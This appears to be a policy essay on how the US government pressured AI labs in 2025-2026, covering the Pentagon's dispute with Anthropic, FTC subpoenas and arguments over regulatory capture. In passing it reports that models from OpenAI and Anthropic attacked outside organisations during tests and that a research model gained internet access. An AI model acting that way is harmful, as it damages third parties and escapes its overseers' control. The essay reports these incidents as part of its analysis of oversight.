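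The evidence that the order caused the work itself is weaker. In May 2024, when Biden was president, OpenAI published rules that instructed its models to take an objective point of view. Conservatives had complained about left-leaning chatbots for years, and a company with customers of every political opinion has a commercial reason to avoid alienating many of them. The tests also cover more than the order does. The order forbids developers to build in a partisan slant on purpose, while the tests measure slant in the replies whatever its origin, so a company that only wanted to satisfy a federal buyer could have done less.

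The order most likely explains why the two labs published figures that autumn, and perhaps why they put more effort into the subject, but probably not why they wanted neutral models. The political meaning of "bias" had changed since the Biden administration's 2023 commitments, which concerned discrimination against groups of people. The Trump administration was worried about partisan opinions. At least on paper, Anthropic added the new concern without dropping the old one.

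### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The next dispute was about limits the government wanted to remove. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the administration renamed the Department of Defense in 2025, were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

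The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department at first raised no security objection to the two limits. While the limits were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

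That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

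At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. His main point was that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. This rests on a serious principle, since voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not the head of a software company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but disagreed that this obliged Anthropic to supply a tool for a job it thought the tool could not do safely.

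Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential, although the first would label it a danger to national security. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

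On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His department issued the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, had sought an approval role in military operations, and had become hostile in the press.

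Little in the record supported these claims. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't see, change or switch off a model the department has installed. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them for an exception to one of the limits. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

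### How the other labs answered

OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand. By mid-February 2026, all three had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for Pentagon work on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Classified work was harder to settle. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that an official conceded the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. This is unusually direct evidence that the government knew its treatment of one lab would influence the rest.

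xAI accepted the standard first, and a defence official confirmed its agreement for classified systems on 23 February (Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026)). Musk had long criticised rivals as "woke" for their approach to safety, so xAI may have given up little that it valued.

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. They also may not carry out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

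Both clauses are weak because they depend on the government's own rules for their limits. The first requires a person to control a weapon only where department policy already does. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms. On 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. The public reaction had produced a stricter text within days, though sceptics still found the new wording vague.

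OpenAI also argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's had been because they did not depend on contract terms alone. It runs the models in its own cloud, keeps control of its filters and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. It claims that this setup can't power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the weapon itself. The Californian court's account supports part of the comparison, since Anthropic could neither enforce its two limits technically nor see whether the department kept to them. OpenAI's contract terms were looser than Anthropic's, but it had some ability to check compliance. Which approach protects people better depends on whether OpenAI would cut off a military customer, and that has not been publicly tested.

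Google signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified work in late April. It accepted "all lawful use" and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which OpenAI says it did not do (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Google still says that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirations with no legal force.

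In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing from a contest is easier than insisting on a limit in a contract, because the customer can choose another entrant.

The pressure therefore removed safeguards at every lab, including Anthropic, which had given up most of its military restrictions before the dispute became public. Anthropic kept only the last two. It did so against the government's wishes and, according to its own evidence in court, at the risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars or more in cancelled contracts.

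### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

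The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one, on the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it had refused to suspend that designation during "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the September ruling that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

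Katsas's point is stronger than the claim about sabotage. A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests before the customer receives it, so a buyer may reasonably worry about a supplier that disapproves of some of the buyer's work. But every lab trains its models to refuse things, and the argument could apply to any supplier with opinions about its customers' work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive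 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In practice the Pentagon has kept moving away from Claude. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports, and he insisted after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the department to buy from it.

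Lin's ruling offers a workable way to distinguish a demanding customer from a government using its power. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. A buyer that leaves because it dislikes the terms is exerting ordinary market pressure, however large it is. But no ordinary buyer can order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the supplier, as Hegseth's announcement did. OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating with a customer that had threatened to do this to one of their competitors and then did. Their agreements may look like normal sales, but nobody knows what terms they would have held out for without that example.

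### Mythos and access before release

Despite the dispute, other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos only to selected partners for defensive security work. The model could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving the model to any outsider, and later gave government partners access.

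On 17 April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. The NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around then, according to news reports cited in the California case. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks before, on Trump's instructions. Lin treated the discussions about Mythos as further evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

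No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and the administration had not yet proposed any check on new models, so Anthropic can't have been responding to the federal measures that followed. It gave up sales by limiting the release, but it may have gained politically, since it could show officials both a remarkable model and its own caution when it badly needed allies in Washington. The danger was enough to explain the decision without that motive, because people can use the same ability to find security flaws to fix them or to break in.

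Mythos changed the administration's attitude more than any argument about AI safety had. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible executive order that would require future models with serious security implications to be proven safe before public release. That would have amounted to a licensing system. The order Trump issued in June was much weaker, setting up a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to their models before release.

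CAISI, the government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration, so it now had access to the models of five large developers. The evidence that the government influenced the new agreements is fairly good. The three companies had not made such agreements in the previous two years, no ordinary customer had asked for the testing, and the White House was considering compulsory measures when the companies signed.

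The labs may also have reasons other than political pressure to cooperate with government testers. Google, Microsoft and xAI all sell to the government, so cooperating helps them maintain good relations with a customer. The labs also benefit from the tests, since government specialists know things about weapons and hacking that company staff may not. Because both sides find the tests useful, the two older agreements may have needed little pressure to survive a change of president and the renaming of the institute that had signed them.

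The scheme's main limitation is that companies can stay out of it, and those that expect a bad result have the most reason to do so. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the scheme cannot force a lab to hand over a model or fine a lab that refuses. Nothing suggests that it had become compulsory by November, when Amodei was still asking Congress to require outside testing by law.

The government used compulsion once, on 12 June, when it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreigners, and the government has more often applied them to AI chips than to chatbots. This is the easiest of the measures described here to attribute to government pressure, because no buyer wants a rule that shuts out its foreign employees,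 and Anthropic had been offering the models to customers in other countries.

The directive's effect on safety is less clear. It would have made foreign misuse harder, but it did nothing about misuse by Americans and would have denied the models to foreign organisations defending their networks. It also conflicted with Anthropic's cooperation with Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September, so the government must have relaxed the restriction or allowed exceptions by then. Labs can hardly plan safeguards around a rule that lasts a few weeks, and Chatham House complained of mixed signals over another change in the government's Mythos policy.

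### The trade regulator's subpoenas

The summer's accidents also brought in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 30 September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The FTC then confirmed that it was looking at them and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers.

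On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. A person familiar with the matter said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same person expected the agency to compel top executives to testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

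The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC's legal theory, since the agency can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what happened inside the company. Lawyers had said in 2023 that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments this way, and the probe could finally bring legal consequences for breaking such promises.

Consumer protection law is still poorly suited to this kind of accident. The victims of the summer's attacks were organisations whose computers the models broke into, and most were not customers misled by an advertisement. A company might satisfy the FTC by describing its safeguards more accurately, without improving them. It might also promise less, as labs may do under California's SB 53.

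Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies routinely warn about the possible effects of investigations, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic had changed anything.

The improvements the labs made after the summer are hard to credit to the FTC. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI the day before news of the federal investigation broke, and the EU sent both companies formal requests in the same month as the FTC. All three were asking roughly the same questions about the same accidents, and the labs' customers had reason to ask them too.

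The FTC investigation also suggests that the administration does not simply reward friendly labs and punish hostile ones. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's contract and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, yet both received subpoenas on the same day. OpenAI's cooperation on military work did not protect it from another agency's questions about its safety record.

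## The charge that safety spending is a way to shape regulation

Governments press the labs to adopt safety measures, and the labs try to influence governments in return. Some critics think the wish to influence governments explains most of the safety work the public hears about. In their view, labs spend money on safety and publicise it so that future rules will suit them.

The charge could be true even if no one is lying. A lab warns that AI could be dangerous, does expensive safety work, and offers that work to legislators as a model. Legislators have few experts of their own, so they copy it. The lab then complies at little extra cost, while smaller rivals have to start spending. Tougher proposals lose support because the companies seem to have the problem under control. When officials need advice on applying the new rules, they call the lab's staff and the outside testers who work with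 it.

This account combines three claims that need different evidence: that safety work raises rivals' costs by leading to rules that only large firms can easily meet, that it forestalls stricter rules, and that it gives labs influence over the people who write and apply the rules. A lab could hardly pursue the first two aims with the same bill, because burdening rivals takes a demanding law and forestalling regulation takes a weak law or none. It might, however, want strict rules on one subject and none on another.

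### Who makes the charge

The claim about rivals' costs has the most prominent supporters. Venture capitalist Bill Gurley made it in September 2023. He described how Verizon and Comcast had lobbied for Pennsylvania laws that protected them from new competitors, then showed an article about Sam Altman urging senators to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2025, Vice President Vance suggested that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

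On 14 October 2025, about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder to whom Sacks was replying, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. Anthropic didn't write either of California's bills, so "principally responsible" goes too far.

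The argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that the leading labs slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. He also wanted the government to mediate or at least enable the talks, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on how fast they develop products. Sacks answered that the labs wanted the law "suspended so you can form a cartel". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson quotes this reply in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He argues that an audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large one can easily afford it. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, and Erickson points out that Amodei's essay didn't mention it.

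In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies defining them. He compares the plan for outside evaluators with the American system of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. The firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

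In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about staff. He asks who would pay evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's employees and have the same skills but earn perhaps a fifth as much. He expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company. Amodei had cited banks, where government supervisors work alongside employees, but Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the government requires it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

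Academic critics claim that safety work forestalls regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that evaluations and red teaming can shift regulators' attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls. Karpf makes a related point, citing former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively.

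Several of the accusers have interests of their own. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a campaign group, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers, so Gomez gains if governments become wary of depending on a few American labs. He was already arguing against that dependence in Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026). These interests don't prove Sacks or Gomez wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because he profits from them has to discount theirs too.

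### Stigler's theory, and the bootleggers

The main source for the theory is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler, a Chicago economist, started from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can try to use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

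Keeping out competitors is often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, which attracts new firms that want a share of it. Stigler's main example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

He also tested the idea on the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to road transport. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. The example is relevant to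 AI because the motives were mixed. Railways wanted to hold trucks back, but heavy trucks did damage poor roads.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that his most famous line is overstated. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a more moderate version, described on the blog Conversable Economist (2022). A safety rule can do more good than harm and still reduce competition. The Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market. A law on frontier AI could likewise protect the public while also protecting the biggest labs from competition.

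Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied a public argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves, and regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer.

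The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading labs as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that such alliances need not be cynical. It thinks the labs have a motive to support regulation because competition is fierce and the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023. It adds that a company may have a less aggressive motive and help write the rules because it expects worse ones otherwise.

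The comparison fails in two ways. A lab that supports a law on frontier models has to obey it, whereas bootleggers didn't have to obey the Sunday laws. Sincere and self-interested people can also work for the same lab, or one person can be both. Showing that Amodei believes his warnings therefore doesn't answer the charge, which Karpf makes while accepting that Amodei believes them. But even if Anthropic would profit from a law, it might behave the same way if it wouldn't.

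### Heading off a law

While Stigler and Yandle explain why a company might want a law, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why it might clean up its own conduct to avoid one. To get a new law, people must organise, lobby and wait. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30, so that campaigning would leave the public 70 better off. If the company voluntarily provides 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The economists used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where membership had grown.

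In this example the public is no worse off without the law. But the bargain depends on two conditions that are hard to meet with AI. People must be able to see what the company provides, and the company must keep providing it after campaigners stop pressing for it. The first condition fails for measures such as the protection of model weights, which labs keep partly secret for good reasons. The second is hard to meet because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its general duty to pause.

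The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known test of a voluntary scheme of this kind. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association drew up a code on pollution and safety. It required its members to adopt the code but set no explicit penalties for failing to follow it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, uses plants' emissions reports to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996.

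Companies that polluted more were more likely to take part, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation it gives them more than its discipline. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later allowed for differences between members and non-members, and estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

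As with Responsible Care, under the frameworks that labs promised at Seoul each company sets its own limits and nobody punishes a breach. But King and Lenox's result doesn't automatically apply to AI, because the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care had a reputation to repair, while the first labs to publish frameworks were among those most worried about AI's dangers.

King and Lenox could also measure plants' toxic emissions, because an American law passed in 1986 made plants report them whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable measure exists for the risk from AI models, so researchers such as Wang and colleagues have had to score what companies publish. The chemical case suggests that self-regulation is easiest to judge once the law has forced companies to disclose the results.

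### What researchers have found about AI companies

AI has the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. These features create an opportunity for capture but don't show that it has happened, and two studies have looked for evidence that it has.

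For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly with Americans from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company persuading legislators to pass a good law does not count as capture.

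Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were sceptical. One thought labs weren't yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The other said that barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This argument holds up better, because a start-up that can't afford the computing power couldn't compete at the frontier even if no audit were required.

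The most careful version of the claim about rivals' costs came from a former congressional staffer, who said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was meant to create practices that regulation could adopt, so it was open about this part of the charge. Whether those practices are good for the public remains in dispute.

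The interviews offer more support for the claim that labs influence the people who write rules. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies decide which problems officials discuss, as an important channel. They named lobbying and similar contact in 13 interviews, funding of academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Some experts worried that Anthropic's RSP and the White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. One said that companies pick out examples of responsible behaviour partly to show that they need less regulation, which is almost exactly the forestalling claim.

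However, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The researchers warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate. They also note that companies sometimes make these accusations to serve their own interests, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Their sample was small and not random, and they collected opinions about influence without measuring its effect on any law. They conducted the interviews before any American state had passed a law on frontier models.

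In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles dated from the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between 2023 and 2025. The two most common categories were efforts to shape the debate and efforts to get round the law, such as by contentious interpretations of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour rules.

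Companies and politicians most often justified this behaviour by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. All three are arguments against regulation, so they are poor evidence for Sacks's allegation that labs exaggerate danger to get strict rules. Sacks's own side of the debate also uses them regularly. In September 2026 he said that it was up to developers to make sure their technology was safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), which is close to the outcome that critics of self-regulation fear.

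The findings fit an effort to forestall rules much better, but they don't show that safety spending is part of it. A company can complain about red tape without spending anything on safety. Testing the charge would require counting how often companies pointed to their own safety work as a reason not to legislate. News reports are also an uneven sample, since journalists write about conflict more than agreement. Birhane and colleagues counted how often the press described a tactic, which doesn't show how often it worked. The four events also don't cover the period since mid-2025, when some labs began asking for binding law.

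### Where the money goes

Companies' spending on direct influence is easier to find than their spending on safety. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of American lobbyists working on AI grew by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members were with industry. TechNet, a trade association that later opposed SB 53, spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

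Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. A lab that only wanted access to officials could get a great deal of it by lobbying, for less than the cost of a small safety team. People who make the charge can answer that lobbyists are more persuasive when their company has a reputation for caution, which the safety team provides.

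Election spending has been much larger, and the biggest early sums went to opponents of strict rules. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a political group called Leading the Future was launching with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides were trying to buy influence, but for opposing policies, so it makes little sense to speak of a single industry strategy.

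The best-known figure for safety spending comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announced its commitments. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team over four years. The team, called Superalignment, was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team its 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

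These events are roughly what we would expect if OpenAI wanted the announcement more than the research. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023, which became a shrinking share of the total as the company grew. But the same events fit a company where people who sincerely wanted the research lost out to people who wanted the chips for products. Either way, there was no one to enforce the promise, because no customer had paid for alignment research and no regulator had asked for a fixed share of computing power.

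Outsiders can't easily compare other safety spending, even when a company publishes a figure, because a lab that wants to look careful can include work that also serves its business. A filter against weapons questions is plainly a safety cost, but protecting model weights also protects the company's most valuable property, and research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product.

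### The replies

Amodei's main answer to the claim about rivals' costs is that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. In August 2026 he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier labs and give their smaller competitors an advantage. The revenue and computing thresholds in SB 53 support his argument.

Exemptions for small companies don't completely answer the charge. Stigler noticed that political decisions usually treat small firms generously, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. He thought regulation could favor small firms in this way and still serve the industry. Legislators may therefore exempt small companies because they listen to those companies, even if large ones gave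 nothing up.

For a company just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, a fixed cost such as an audit would take up a share of revenue 130 times as large as it would for Anthropic at its August revenue. But even a $5 million audit would cost the smaller company only 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to drive out a business that can afford to train a frontier model.

Rules could also favour one large company over another. Erickson thinks Meta is the company most exposed to a federal approval process, because it gives away open models that weaken the market for closed ones. Meta is too large to benefit from a size exemption. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks, but it is unclear how much room he means.

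Labs have also supported rules that bind themselves, as Anthropic did with SB 53. As the former staffer's argument implies, complying with the law was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a lab without a framework, so its support is only modest evidence of good faith. Other large labs' opposition to California's bills is stronger evidence against Sacks's charge, because those labs would probably have supported the bills if laws on frontier models protected the leading companies. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which again suggests that they want to weaken rules.

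Kahn also argues that safety rules rarely destroy competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them must meet food safety laws and big chains can do so more easily. But a frontier lab costs much more to open than a restaurant, so the example is better evidence about regulation in general than about AI.

Costly acts that no law required may be the best evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about appearances would avoid them. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in summer 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face. When it described the pause in August, some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it tightened its test environments and increased monitoring of its models' reasoning. OpenAI said it also paused because it had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra, which had not taken part in the attack,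 posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework.

OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

No law required either pause, but both came while California and the EU were applying intense political pressure. A company trying to ward off harsher measures might well have paused too. Pausing was also the obvious response to losing control of a model, and a company might do it simply to protect itself from another accident. The mention of Astra is more informative because it suggests that a rule OpenAI had written for itself affected what it did, although the attack made the rule much easier to follow.

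Anthropic's decision to delay its next generation of models raises the same difficulty, because Amodei presented it as an argument for legislation. Karpf had already said in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which would have cost more.

The labs have answered the claim about influence least well. Altman has discussed tools for pacing AI development with the White House, and told reporters that OpenAI researchers helped shape a petition by lab employees asking for such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Neither is improper, but few campaign groups have that kind of access.

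Sacks also questions the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. Erickson points to Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic who also fund AI safety groups, and says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on safety advocacy. Moskovitz's foundation was supporting work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so his funding can't have begun as a way to help the company, though it could help Anthropic now.

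METR's record on independence is mixed. It published a more precise figure for Anthropic's progress than Anthropic did, which a captive evaluator would have had little reason to do. But it also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards after the summer's attack, and in both cases it depended on the lab for access.

### Evidence that would count against each side

Critics can easily accuse a lab of regulatory capture in a way that no evidence could disprove. If the lab opposes a law, they can say it is trying to weaken regulation, and if it supports one, they can say it is trying to burden its rivals. Separating the three claims makes each easier to test.

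Sacks's claim about rivals' costs would be much weaker if Anthropic supported a rule that cost it more than its competitors. Strict liability for harm is the obvious candidate, since the labs with the most users would carry most of the risk. Lobbying to lower the size thresholds or to restrict open models well behind the frontier would make his claim much stronger.

If companies use voluntary safety measures to forestall regulation, we would expect them to point to those measures when they argue against a bill, then relax them once the bill fails. Companies have already relaxed some measures, but partly because of competition. A lab's behavior would be hard to explain this way if it asked for binding rules stricter than its own practice and kept supporting them when they were close to passing. OpenAI's leaders now say they want SB 53 strengthened, and the next California bill will test whether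 they keep supporting stricter rules.

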